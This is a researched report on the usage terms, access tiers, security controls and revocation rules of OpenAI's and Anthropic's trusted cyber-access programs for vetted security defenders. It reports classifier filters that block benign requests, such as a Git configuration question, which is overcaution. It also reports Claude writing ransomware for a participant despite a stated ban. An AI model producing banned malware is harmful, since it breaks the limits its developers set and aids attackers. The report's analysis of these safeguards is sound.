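# Usage conditions, logging and revocation in trusted AI security access agreements

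## Which programs exist and which documents bind a participant

Under a trusted access program, an AI developer loosens the cyber safeguards on its models for applicants it has vetted, on stated conditions. These safeguards are refusals trained into the model and separate automated classifiers that block or flag prompts and outputs about hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs, and both expanded them in the second half of 2026. The participants are security firms, companies' own security teams, government bodies and, at the lowest tier, individual researchers. In exchange for access, they accept duties set out in several documents, some of which are not public.

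### Why developers block security work by default

The difficulty is dual-use work, which is security work that helps both defenders and attackers. The standard example is an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine. A company's tester writes one to find out whether a flaw is dangerous and whether the patch fixes it, while a criminal writes the same code to break in. Their requests can be identical, so a developer that looks only at the request must either help both or refuse both.

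By default, developers mostly block cybersecurity requests from attackers and defenders alike, which hinders defensive work. OpenAI, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), acknowledged that its misuse filters can also block legitimate defensive work. Axios, in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic had gone further in April 2026, when it withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic later released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public but blocked dual-use cyber work on it, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity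 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Vetting provides information missing from the prompt: who is asking, for which employer, and with what authorization (permission to test a system from someone with authority over it). The developer can then lift some of the blocks, and how many depends on the access tier. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, the lower access tier, which removes the filters, it completed only 2.0% because its trained refusals were still in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and reserves for the higher tier, completed 95.0%. The test contains only advanced requests, so it probably understates how much Blue helps with work such as analysing malware or checking a patch.

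OpenAI tells applicants in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access* (as of 28 November 2026), that vetting will not prevent all misuse and that it works alongside the safeguards that remain in place. The contract conditions cover some of the misuse that these measures do not prevent.

### Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program

OpenAI's program was called Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), and its contract terms use that name. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an OpenAI help-center guide, describes Daybreak Access as the TAC program and Blue and Red as tiers within it. OpenAI introduced the tiers on 10 August 2026. Blue loosens safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work. Red is for advanced authorized testing and also gives access to the specially trained cyber models. A government track, GTAC, has additional terms.

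The access each tier provides has changed since August. According to OpenAI's Daybreak help page of 30 November 2026, Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organization has Red. GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval, even for organizations with Red. A large contract does not guarantee access, and after approval an administrator still has to turn access on for particular users or projects.

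Daybreak covers internal use, meaning work by the participant's own staff on systems the participant owns or is authorized to test. Security vendors that want to build the models into what they sell go through a separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which started in June 2026 (ITPro, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*). Under that program, the partner keeps the model access and does not pass it to the customer (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, August 2026).

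Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a hand-picked group through Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026. The group included eleven named partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries, on 2 June. The same month, a US government directive suspended access to the successor model, Mythos 5.

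The Cyber Verification Program (CVP) first appeared as a footnote to the Glasswing launch, and was meant for professionals whose work the coming safeguards would interrupt. For months it had a single level, for the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email of 2 September 2026 that a participant called Fintable posted, shows how that level worked. Anthropic lifted the default block on basic penetration testing (a simulated attack on a system), red teaming and bug bounty work for one named account only.

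On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and announced that Glasswing members would move into the highest. Every CVP tier includes the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so a higher tier means fewer blocks, whereas a higher Daybreak tier also gives access to different models. Internal use is again the default, and external use, meaning work or products for the participant's customers, needs separate approval.

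The table is based on OpenAI's help page of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's government terms of August 2026, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) (the "CVP help page") as it stood on 2 December.

| Tier | Who may apply | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over; organizations | Vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation |
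| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises only | Advanced authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| OpenAI: government track (GTAC) | Government bodies; contractors and vendors supporting them | Defensive work for an approved government mission, government systems or protected infrastructure |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals; organizations | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation |
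| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations only | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations only, after a review involving the US government | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |

Anthropic names Google and Microsoft as Glasswing partners and as cloud hosts for its models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents do not establish whether Google, Microsoft or the French developer Mistral publish comparable terms for vetted access to their own models.

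### How the contract documents stack

OpenAI's Services Agreement is the base contract for its business customers. The May 2025 version incorporates the company's usage policies by reference, so a customer who accepts the agreement also accepts the policies. If a company has signed a negotiated Enterprise Agreement, that is its base contract instead.

The full text of the TAC addendum appears in English on OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay-language edition of the application form, as it stood on 8 August 2026. OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers two days later, so the addendum mentions neither and has one set of rules for all participating organizations, with extra clauses for government work. OpenAI has since renamed the form and may have revised the terms. The addendum binds "the entity named in the Intake Form", so it applies to organizations. Individuals apply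 for Blue by another route.

OpenAI defines the addendum as the printed terms together with the applicant's answers on the form. The applicant warrants that those answers are true and must report material changes for as long as it uses the program. A false answer, or a failure to report in writing that an answer no longer holds, is a material breach of both the addendum and the main agreement. For example, if a software company writes that it will review its own code and a year later starts testing suppliers' networks, it must report the change to OpenAI in writing, even if every supplier has consented.

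After approval, participants receive a confirmation that identifies the approved models, users, and workspace or project. OpenAI tells participants in its onboarding guide to stay within that scope.

When these layers conflict, the order form prevails under the Services Agreement, followed by the service-specific terms, the agreement itself and then the policies. Program addenda are not in this ranking. OpenAI partly addresses the omission in the addendum, which requires the participant to cover third-party claims arising from misuse "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" in the Services Agreement and removes the agreement's limits on the customer's liability. Elsewhere, the ranking is a matter of interpretation. For instance, OpenAI promises in the agreement to make reasonable efforts to give notice before a suspension, but in the addendum it reserves the right to suspend TAC access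 in its sole discretion. Lawyers generally let a specific term override a general one, which favours the addendum. A participant with enough bargaining power could remove the doubt by writing the ranking into its order form, which takes priority over the other documents.

Anthropic's published contract is less detailed on this subject. The *Service Specific Terms*, in a copy of 7 November 2026, supplement Anthropic's general commercial terms and prevail over them in a conflict. Section G covers trusted access and verification programs in a few sentences. Anthropic may offer optional programs and will present any additional program terms to the customer before access begins. The customer must accept those terms to take part. Anthropic may suspend, change or end the program, or one customer's participation in it, "with notice, if any, as specified in the applicable program terms".

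Under section G, a second document governs how much warning a participant gets before losing access, the point a participant would most want to check in advance. Applicants see that document in Anthropic's Verification Portal, the website where they apply. Those seeking approval for external use must also accept a Cyber Defender Partner Addendum there. Section G does not specify whether the program terms take precedence over the rest of the contract. Anthropic's Usage Policy continues to apply in full in every tier.

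Access through a cloud provider brings additional terms. A company that uses Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, accepts a Bedrock edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement in place of the ordinary one. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) states that the company still needs OpenAI's approval, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* refers customers to Amazon's own service terms. Anthropic likewise requires customers who buy through a cloud marketplace to comply with the marketplace's policies. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, a CVP participant must also accept the Advanced AI Safety Addendum before its access works.

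### How help pages change the rules

OpenAI's help-center articles contain most of the rules a participant encounters day to day, and OpenAI can change them quickly. The articles are not on its list of contractual policies, which covers the service-specific terms, the usage policies and a policy on sharing and publication.

The addendum provides some of the legal basis by allowing OpenAI to make continued use of TAC conditional on the participant accepting additional requirements. The Services Agreement also bars customers from exceeding usage limits described in OpenAI's "Documentation", a term broad enough to include public help articles. But much of the enforcement is technical. When OpenAI decides that Blue no longer loosens safeguards on the newest model, the model refuses the affected requests without OpenAI having to invoke a contract clause.

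Eligibility has changed in the same way. OpenAI's 10 August announcement described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organizations. By 30 November, the help page restricted Red to organizations, apart from some individuals with exceptional access. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to adopt a hardware security key or lose access. Anthropic has announced on its CVP page that Defense Access will require stronger login and key controls from 15 December 2026. A workspace that does not meet the requirements stays inactive in Anthropic's developer console.

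Even the formal documents can change without a new signature. OpenAI may update the Services Agreement and its policies by posting the new text, with at least thirty days' notice if it judges the effect on the customer to be material, and continued use counts as acceptance. Updates do not apply to order forms that customers have already signed, except for services or features launched after signing. That exception matters a good deal because the useful models in this field are a few months old.

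A participant can also find it hard to establish later which rule applied on a given day. OpenAI's help articles have relative time stamps, such as "Updated: 9 days ago", and no version number. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed Mythos 5.1 among its models. By 2 December the page also listed Mythos 5.2, but its notice was still dated 6 October. A participant that may have to defend its conduct should save a dated copy of each page it relies on.

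### Which texts are public

Anyone can read OpenAI's standard Services Agreement and usage policies, the August 2026 text of the TAC addendum with its government terms, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, and both companies' help pages. The CVP terms are not public, but applicants can download them as a PDF with their application. One of their rules is known from Anthropic's help page, which says that serving customers without explicit approval violates the CVP terms and is a ground for removal.

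The only public documents for Project Glasswing are announcements. In June Anthropic required each new organization to meet its security requirements before getting access, but did not list them in its announcement. The Enterprise Agreements that some customers have negotiated with OpenAI are also private, as are the confirmations that set each participant's approved users and models.

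## Deciding whether a task and a target are permitted

Before a job starts, a participant should check, in order, whether the purpose is allowed, whether someone with authority over the target has agreed to the test, and whether the terms allow the technique at the participant's tier. The job must pass all three checks. A hospital with a good reason to test a supplier's server still needs the supplier's permission, and that permission does not lift a developer's ban on a technique.

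Approval for a program changes what the model will help with, but it does not establish that a particular task or target is permitted. The right to attack a machine has to come from whoever controls it. OpenAI states on its Daybreak page that the program does not authorize activity outside systems that participants own or have explicit permission to test.

### Is the purpose allowed?

In the TAC addendum, OpenAI grants access only for "Approved Use Cases", which it defines as "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". These include real-world security testing, vulnerability research and defensive readiness, and exclude uses that "may cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access". The work must also comply with OpenAI's usage policies and its Cyber Abuse Policy.

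Defensive work can include many attack techniques. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed penetration testing, red teaming (imitating a real adversary to see how an organization copes), investigating ways around detection tools, and taking malware apart as permitted work. The addendum's exclusion of work that "may" cause disruption is harder to interpret. Almost any test of a live system may disrupt it, so a literal reading would rule out the real-world testing that OpenAI approves of in the same clause. The sensible reading is that OpenAI excludes work that aims at disruption or takes no care to avoid it. But the addendum does not spell this out, so it is worth keeping a test plan with backups and a stopping rule on file.

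The government track is narrower because the work must serve the government's own mission, systems or protected infrastructure. OpenAI excludes general corporate security and commercial product development. A defense contractor can therefore use this access on the agency's systems but not to test the contractor's own office network, even though the ordinary program would allow that. Separately, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require any customer to get OpenAI's review and approval before using its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement.

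Anthropic's purpose test depends on what the participant wrote when it applied. In its approval email of September 2026, Anthropic limited the loosened safeguards to the use cases described in the application. The tiered program still requires a description of the work. Anthropic counts bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure as internal use, provided that the participant does them independently and not for a client. (A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws.)

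### What counts as authorization

OpenAI allows work on systems, applications, accounts, networks or data that the participant owns, operates or is "explicitly authorized to test or analyze", so a participant cannot infer consent from the owner's silence or from a friendly relationship with the owner. Anthropic's general *Usage Policy* accepts any of three grounds: the user owns or operates the system, the system's owner has authorized the work, or the work is within the scope of an authorized bug bounty program or a vulnerability disclosure policy (published rules for reporting flaws, usually without payment). The activity must also be lawful.

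An organization that owns a system still needs to establish who can authorize tests on it. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. In a hospital, that might be the chief information officer or the manager responsible for the clinical system being tested, but it would not normally be the tester. These terms do not prescribe a form for the permission, but security firms customarily put it in writing, listing the addresses to be tested, the dates, the permitted techniques, the excluded systems and a number to call if something breaks. This document is the participant's best evidence of permission if the developer later questions the work.

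A bug bounty works differently because the owner publicly consents in advance to testing by anyone who follows the rules. Anthropic's policies on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programs, are typical. In one version, Anthropic excludes denial-of-service attacks, phishing and other social engineering, and takeovers of other people's accounts. In another, Anthropic presumes that researchers are acting in good faith if, among other things, they avoid destroying data or disrupting its systems. A researcher who breaks the rules may lose both the permission and the reward.

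Third-party hosting complicates permission because it splits control. A hospital that rents a cloud server has authority over the software it installed there, but not over the provider's underlying equipment. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft have for years published rules that let customers test their own cloud resources, within limits, without asking first. Both allow denial-of-service tests only under special arrangements. If the vendor runs the whole application and the customer only logs in, the customer usually has no right to test it unless the contract grants one.

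#### The legal background

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. It is a separate offence to knowingly send code or commands and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. Damage includes making a system unavailable. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain.

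The developers' terms probably prohibit more than the statute does on this point. If a hospital lets a tester into a server but forbids password guessing, a tester who guesses passwords has exceeded that permission and broken OpenAI's terms, whether or not a court would find a crime.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Act for good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make that class of devices or services safer. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, prevent a system's owner from suing, or make uninvited access authorized. A researcher who meets the definition could still breach both developers' terms.

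European Union law has a similar starting point. Under a 2013 directive, member states must criminalize intentional access to information systems "without right", which means access that neither the owner (or another right holder) nor national law permits. This definition leaves room for national exceptions, and Belgium introduced one in 2023. Belgian researchers may look for flaws without the owner's consent if they have no intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and report promptly to the organization and the national cybersecurity centre. But a researcher who relied on that exception alone would not meet Anthropic's conditions, because Anthropic requires ownership, consent or a disclosure program as well as legality. The researcher would probably also fail OpenAI's requirement for explicit authorization.

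### Which techniques the terms allow

OpenAI has published two wordings of its Cyber Abuse Policy. The one in the TAC addendum is mainly a list of what counts as cyber abuse. It includes unauthorized access, exploitation, the theft of credentials or data, malware and destructive capabilities, and social engineering (tricking people instead of machines). It also includes evasion, lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next), denial-of-service activity (overloading a system until it stops responding), and help for sanctioned entities or known malicious actors.

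A red team routinely does many of these things, so it depends on the exception that follows the list. OpenAI exempts "benign" defensive, educational, research and incident-response work, along with authorized security testing. The exception does not cover activity that makes real harm possible, targets live systems without permission, or gives an abuser usable help. OpenAI's examples of exempt work are malware and vulnerability analysis, responsible disclosure and red-team planning. They do not include carrying out an attack, but "authorized security testing" is broad enough to cover it, and Daybreak Red would have little use otherwise.

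The other wording was on OpenAI's help page by June 2026 and was still there on 30 November. In this version, OpenAI defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The definition includes dual-use activities carried out "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", but does not name any techniques.

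The two wordings give the same answer for most authorized testing. They can differ when a technique is on the addendum's list and the owner has plainly consented. For example, suppose a company gives its tester written permission to flood a server with traffic. Under the help-page wording, that permission is nearly enough, but under the addendum the tester must also fit within the exception and its conditions. The help page is clearer about exceeding permission, which the addendum covers only through its reference to live systems. An organization should satisfy both wordings. The addendum does not bind individuals with Daybreak Blue, so they go by the help-page wording and the general usage policies.

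For the government track, OpenAI has a separate list of banned uses: offensive operations, sabotage, phishing, deploying or improving malware, stealing credentials, exfiltrating data, denial of service and gaining unauthorized access. The list does not repeat the exception for authorized testing. Because these terms apply in addition to the general ones, a government team should assume it cannot use this access for a phishing drill, even on its own agency's staff.

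Anthropic sorts techniques by access tier. Defense Access covers defensive work, including detection engineering (writing rules that spot intrusions) and validating vulnerabilities. Red Team Access covers authorized attacks, including adversary emulation and developing exploits and offensive tools. Specialized Access extends this work to critical systems such as flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Applicants for that tier must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most such operators.

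The boundary between the lower two tiers is unclear because validating a flaw often means writing an exploit for it, and exploit development is classed as Red Team work. This most affects bug bounty hunters who apply as individuals, since they can only get Defense Access and many bounty programs expect a working demonstration.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference, physical damage, large-scale destruction of data or devices, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The list is not complete, and Anthropic makes no exception when the owner consents. Before the tiers existed, Anthropic also blocked approved users from building command-and-control servers (machines through which an attacker directs compromised computers), carrying out mass data exfiltration and developing ransomware. Ransomware is hard to separate from extortion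 and destruction, but command-and-control servers are standard red-team equipment. These servers may now come under "offensive tool development", or Anthropic may still block them, so a team that needs them should ask first.

In a post about the classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explained that it prohibits techniques that help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledged that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as evasion and exfiltration. It classed penetration testing, privilege escalation and exploit development separately as dual-use work, which it intended to block only until it could restrict access to trusted users. Anthropic can verify a participant's identity through its tiers, but it relies largely on what the participant says to determine whether the work is authorized.

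### Five cases for a hospital's red team

Suppose a private hospital's in-house red team has Daybreak Red from OpenAI and Red Team Access from Anthropic. The table applies the published terms to five jobs. "Unclear" means the terms support more than one answer and the team should get a written answer from the developer.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test of the hospital's own server | Allowed | Allowed if authorized in advance |
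| Test of a patient portal run by an outside vendor | Allowed with the vendor's explicit permission | Needs the vendor's permission; unclear whether it is internal use |
| Bug bounty target outside the stated scope | Barred | Barred |
| Phishing exercise on the hospital's staff | Probably allowed, but the usage policies conflict | Unclear |
| Load test that tries to knock a system over | Unclear, and doubtful on a live system | Barred |

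Testing the hospital's own server is the simplest job. The team can start once whoever is responsible for the server signs the scope. But if the server feeds infusion pumps or bedside monitors, a crash could injure a patient. Anthropic bans disrupting medical devices, which it classes as critical infrastructure, and separately bans causing physical damage. OpenAI bars customers from automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, which could apply to an AI agent that tests a clinical system unattended. Testing an isolated copy removes most of the danger and most of the doubt about what the contracts allow.

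The patient portal carries the hospital's name and holds its patients' records, but the vendor runs the machines, so the hospital's consent is not enough under either developer's terms. With the vendor's explicit permission, the job meets OpenAI's rule for systems a participant does not own. Anthropic's rule is harder to apply. It defines internal use as work on the participant's own code, products and infrastructure, and external use as work for the participant's customers or on a product they use. Testing a supplier's system for the hospital's own protection does not clearly fit either definition. If the vendor has a published disclosure policy, the team can work within its rules, because Anthropic counts independent coordinated disclosure as internal use. The vendor may also host several hospitals on one system, so the permission should state how the team will avoid the other hospitals'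 records.

Suppose the team is testing a device maker's website under a bug bounty, and a flaw leads to an administration server that the program does not list. Neither developer would allow the team to test that server, since OpenAI treats going beyond granted authorization as abuse and Anthropic covers bounty work only "within the program's rules". The team should stop, report what it has found and ask the maker to extend the scope. Because the hospital owns some of the maker's devices, the team could also examine one on a bench, away from patients, if the purchase contract and the law allow it.

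A phishing exercise sends employees fake but convincing emails to find out who clicks. Many hospitals run these exercises, which fit awkwardly under both developers' terms. The addendum lists social engineering as an abuse, but the exception for authorized testing should cover a drill that management has approved. That exception applies only to the Cyber Abuse Policy. OpenAI's usage policies separately ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and have no exception for security drills, although OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case.

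Anthropic's terms have a similar gap. The usage policy's exception for authorized testing applies to the section on compromising computers. The ban on phishing, including websites that imitate legitimate ones, is in the section on fraud, which has no such exception. Anthropic also said in its Fable 5 post that its cyber classifiers do not cover social engineering without malware, but that other classifiers block some activities in that category. The Cyber Verification Program adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so other classifiers could still block an approved team's phishing email. In any case, the hospital can consent for its own mail system and work accounts, but not for employees' private accounts or for a bank whose logo the team wants to copy.

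Whether the load test is permitted depends on what the team is trying to do. If the team raises traffic on the appointment system to the level of a busy Monday and stops when responses slow down, that is ordinary performance engineering and should not need loosened safeguards. If it keeps going until the system fails, the team is carrying out a denial-of-service attack on its own employer. Anthropic bars such attacks in every tier, even though its general usage policy, read alone, would let owners test their own systems. Under OpenAI's help-page wording, the hospital's consent helps the team's case. The case is weaker under the addendum, because denial of service is on the list and Approved Use Cases exclude uses that may cause disruption. Using an isolated test system would strengthen the case with OpenAI. If the system runs in a rented cloud, the provider's restrictions also apply.

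### When permitted work is still blocked

A task that satisfies every term can still be refused. Anthropic warns participants in all tiers that refusals and classifier blocks may affect permitted work, and OpenAI acknowledges that its program does not remove every safeguard. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative. At Fable 5's launch in June, Dianne Penn, an Anthropic head of product management, said that these safeguards might divert some legitimate security work to other models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

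Some blocks have little to do with what the user typed. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German security researcher Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes a coding session in September in which Claude Opus 5.5 stopped mid-answer and the older Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer had not planned anything offensive, and had been interrupted in the same way while tracing an ordinary software crash. A possible cause is that Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. This is a concern for defenders whose files contain malware samples and attack logs. Van de Meer then applied to the program and was accepted, but still thought the restriction was right.

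The filters can also block harmless requests and let prohibited ones through. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the red teamer Helton (2026) describes being blocked in April after asking about configuration options in Git, a common tool for managing code. Anthropic approved Helton's application within days, with a warning that ransomware would stay off limits, but Claude then wrote ransomware for Helton anyway. This happened with Opus 4.7 under the old single-level program, and newer models may behave differently, but it is still a good reason not to treat the model's cooperation as permission. Anthropic also states in its usage policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

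Both accounts of blocks come from before approval. The clearest evidence about refusals after approval is the developers' own guidance. As a trial task, OpenAI asks new organizations to build a demonstration exploit for a known 2025 flaw in React, a popular web framework, and run it only on a local machine. Its guidance includes a sample refusal, in which the model declines to write the exploit and offers a tool that checks for the flaw instead. OpenAI attributes such results to a wrong setting, an old access key, the wrong model or a policy boundary. On Daybreak Blue, a refusal may be intended on that tier, since the model completed few advanced requests there in OpenAI's own test.

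If the setup is correct and the work is plainly defensive, OpenAI asks participants to send Support the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. They should leave out passwords, exploit targets and clients' confidential data. In September, Anthropic had a form for reporting suspected false positives and promised that staff would review the specific block. Participants should have the written scope ready, because the classifier had no access to it.

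Sometimes the block is an administrative mistake. In August 2026, several approved users of Daybreak Blue lost access overnight. One wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they had been working normally until the day before, then saw a notice that they might be ineligible. OpenAI has since apologized for removing access from individual accounts while correcting a fault in its verification process. It invited those users to reapply but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

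## Controlling who uses the access and serving clients with it

A developer approves an organization or a named person, but anyone with a valid login or key can use its model. An administrator then has to give access to the right people and keep everyone else out, including the participant's own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic provide switches and limits for this and make the participant responsible for using them properly.

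### How OpenAI participants limit access

In the TAC addendum, OpenAI uses the term "Approved Access Credentials" for the organization's ID, its API keys and the user IDs approved for the program. An API key is a secret string that lets software use a model without a person logging in. The participant may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it. It is responsible for all activity through the credentials, which on a plain reading includes anything a thief does with a stolen key. It must also cover third-party claims over "any use" of the credentials that breaks the addendum, so a company that leaks a key could have to pay for the damage.

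The participant may not share its credentials with third parties. It also may not share or sell access to the model's capabilities "without OpenAI's express prior written consent". As worded, the consent seems to apply only to the capabilities, so a company might get permission to offer a service based on the model but should not expect permission to lend a client its key. On its help page, OpenAI also rules out embedding the access in a product and proxying, which means relaying outsiders' requests through the participant's account.

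Daybreak is off by default, and API access and ChatGPT access need separate settings. For the API, an owner of the organization's account turns on Blue or Red for a particular project, a compartment with its own keys. Someone who owns only the project cannot change the setting. The project cannot be the default one, which is often where a company's existing traffic runs, so this rule probably keeps some customers' requests from accidentally getting loosened safeguards.

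For ChatGPT and Codex (its coding agent), OpenAI tells workspace owners to turn Daybreak off in the general settings and then on for a specific role. Users who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT must also switch on Daybreak themselves before making a request. Those who sign in with an API key get whatever access the key's project has. Workspace roles do not restrict them, so administrators also need to know who holds the keys.

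Changes to a project can take about 15 minutes to take effect, so administrators should allow for that delay when removing someone. OpenAI also warns in its troubleshooting guide that some older, organization-wide access may continue while a participant moves to project controls. The administrator should confirm that the old access has ended, because otherwise a forgotten project may still have it.

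The more capable models have extra conditions. Organizations must enforce single sign-on (one company login for many services) wherever they use Daybreak Red. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from an approved list of internet addresses (an IP allowlist). The model, which OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026, finds flaws and confirms that they can be exploited, so a stolen API key for it would be especially useful to an attacker.

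### Seats and workspaces at Anthropic

OpenAI names the approved users in each organization's confirmation and publishes no general limit on their number. Anthropic's Defense Access has no default limit for organizations, while an individual's approval covers only that person. Anthropic's two higher tiers allow up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and up to 25 for Specialized Access. Organizations in these two tiers can add people without reapplying, but the people they add must belong to the team named in the application and meet the tier's security requirements.

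In Claude Console, the site where organizations manage API access, every organization administrator counts towards the seat limit, even one who never does security work. If the organization exceeds the limit, every workspace loses CVP access until the number comes down. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes a narrower cutoff that affects only the workspaces assigned to the program. Under the broader wording, a company with two tiers that added one red-team seat too many would also lose access for the incident responders in its separate Defense Access workspace.

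An organization's plan determines how narrowly it can limit access. In the Console, an administrator assigns the program to a workspace other than the default one and adds only the approved users. In Claude Enterprise, the administrator assigns it to a custom role, since the built-in roles do not include it. On a Team plan, access applies to every user. A company with 30 Team users, three of them security staff, would therefore also loosen the safeguards for the other 27. Anthropic advises against giving access to people who do no security work, and to follow that advice the company would have to apply from a Console or Enterprise organization.

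Anthropic also recommends a separate workspace, role or cloud account for each tier. That way, a developer who only needs to check a patch does not get the exploit-writing access meant for the red team.

### What each security control is meant to stop

The developers give few reasons for individual controls. The right-hand column of the table gives the usual purpose of each one in security practice.

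| Control | Where it applies | Attack it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (MFA), a further proof of identity besides a password | Anthropic: every tier | Logging in with a stolen or guessed password |
| Phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key | OpenAI: individuals. Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized, and Defense from 15 December 2026 | A fake login page that captures a password and a one-time code |
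| Single sign-on | OpenAI: Red. Anthropic: Specialized | A former employee using an account that nobody closed |
| API keys that expire within seven days, or no keys | Anthropic: every tier, with differences described below | Using a key found in leaked code or an old backup |
| IP allowlist | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber through the API | Using a stolen key from another network |
| Company-domain accounts and organization-controlled devices | Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized | Getting in through a personal mailbox or home computer |
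| Managed devices with malware protection | Anthropic: Specialized | Malware that copies the session of a user who has already logged in |
| Outbound network controls | Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized | Sending stolen data out, or reaching machines outside a test's scope |
| Background checks | Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized | A malicious employee, or an applicant with a false identity |

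Phishing-resistant login works because the key or device checks the website's address before it responds. A fake page can trick a user into typing a code, but it cannot get a valid response from a hardware key. OpenAI requires individuals with Daybreak Blue to have two secure sign-in methods, at least one of them a certified physical key. A passkey (a login secret that replaces a password) stored on a phone or in a password manager does not meet the hardware requirement. Individual users who belong to a company's ChatGPT Business workspace are not exempt.

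Users who turn off this protection, or no longer have a qualifying key on the account, can lose their approval. They must then verify their identity again, and OpenAI does not guarantee that they will regain access. Recovering a locked account with a saved recovery key requires a 48-hour wait, so it makes sense to register a spare hardware key.

Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* presents the passkey requirement as a way to disrupt the trade in compromised accounts. Yubico sells the keys, but its reasoning about theft is sound, because a criminal with only a copied password cannot log in and so has little to resell. The requirement does much less against an approved user who sells the account and mails the key to the buyer.

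Expiring keys limit how long a leaked key stays useful, but a thief could still have up to a week to use it. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, which removes the long-lived secret. The participant's software proves its identity through a system the company already trusts, such as its cloud provider, and receives a token that soon expires. If someone later finds the token in a log file, it will usually no longer work.

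From 15 December 2026, ordinary MFA will no longer be enough for Defense Access, and seven-day keys will no longer be accepted. Anthropic describes the new rule in one place as a ban on "static or long-lived API keys", but its Console instructions ban all API keys. A participant that moves to federation satisfies both versions. In an October edition of the page, Anthropic told existing CVP customers that their current access would keep its existing security requirements, so a customer from the single-level program should ask which rules apply to it.

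The rules on API keys for Red Team Access are also inconsistent. Applicants must attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, which implies that they may have keys, but the Console instructions require keys to be off for both Red Team and Specialized Access. A team that builds its tools around keys replaced weekly may therefore find that the tools do not work, so it should plan for federation from the start.

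Other controls depend more on what the organization tells Anthropic. The help page lists background checks and outbound network controls without defining how thorough they must be. Anthropic's October edition referred applicants to a separate article, *CVP Security Requirements*, for the details. An organization should get the current text from Anthropic before attesting, because it may have only part of a required control in place. Suppliers' logins deserve the same attention as employees', since a breach in April 2026 involved a vendor's account.

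### When Anthropic allows work for clients

Anthropic requires separate approval for external use, even if a client has consented to the work. A participant must first have CVP approval for internal use, then apply separately for each service or product. It may not serve customers while it waits for approval. Anthropic divides client work into three categories according to how directly the customer can access the model.

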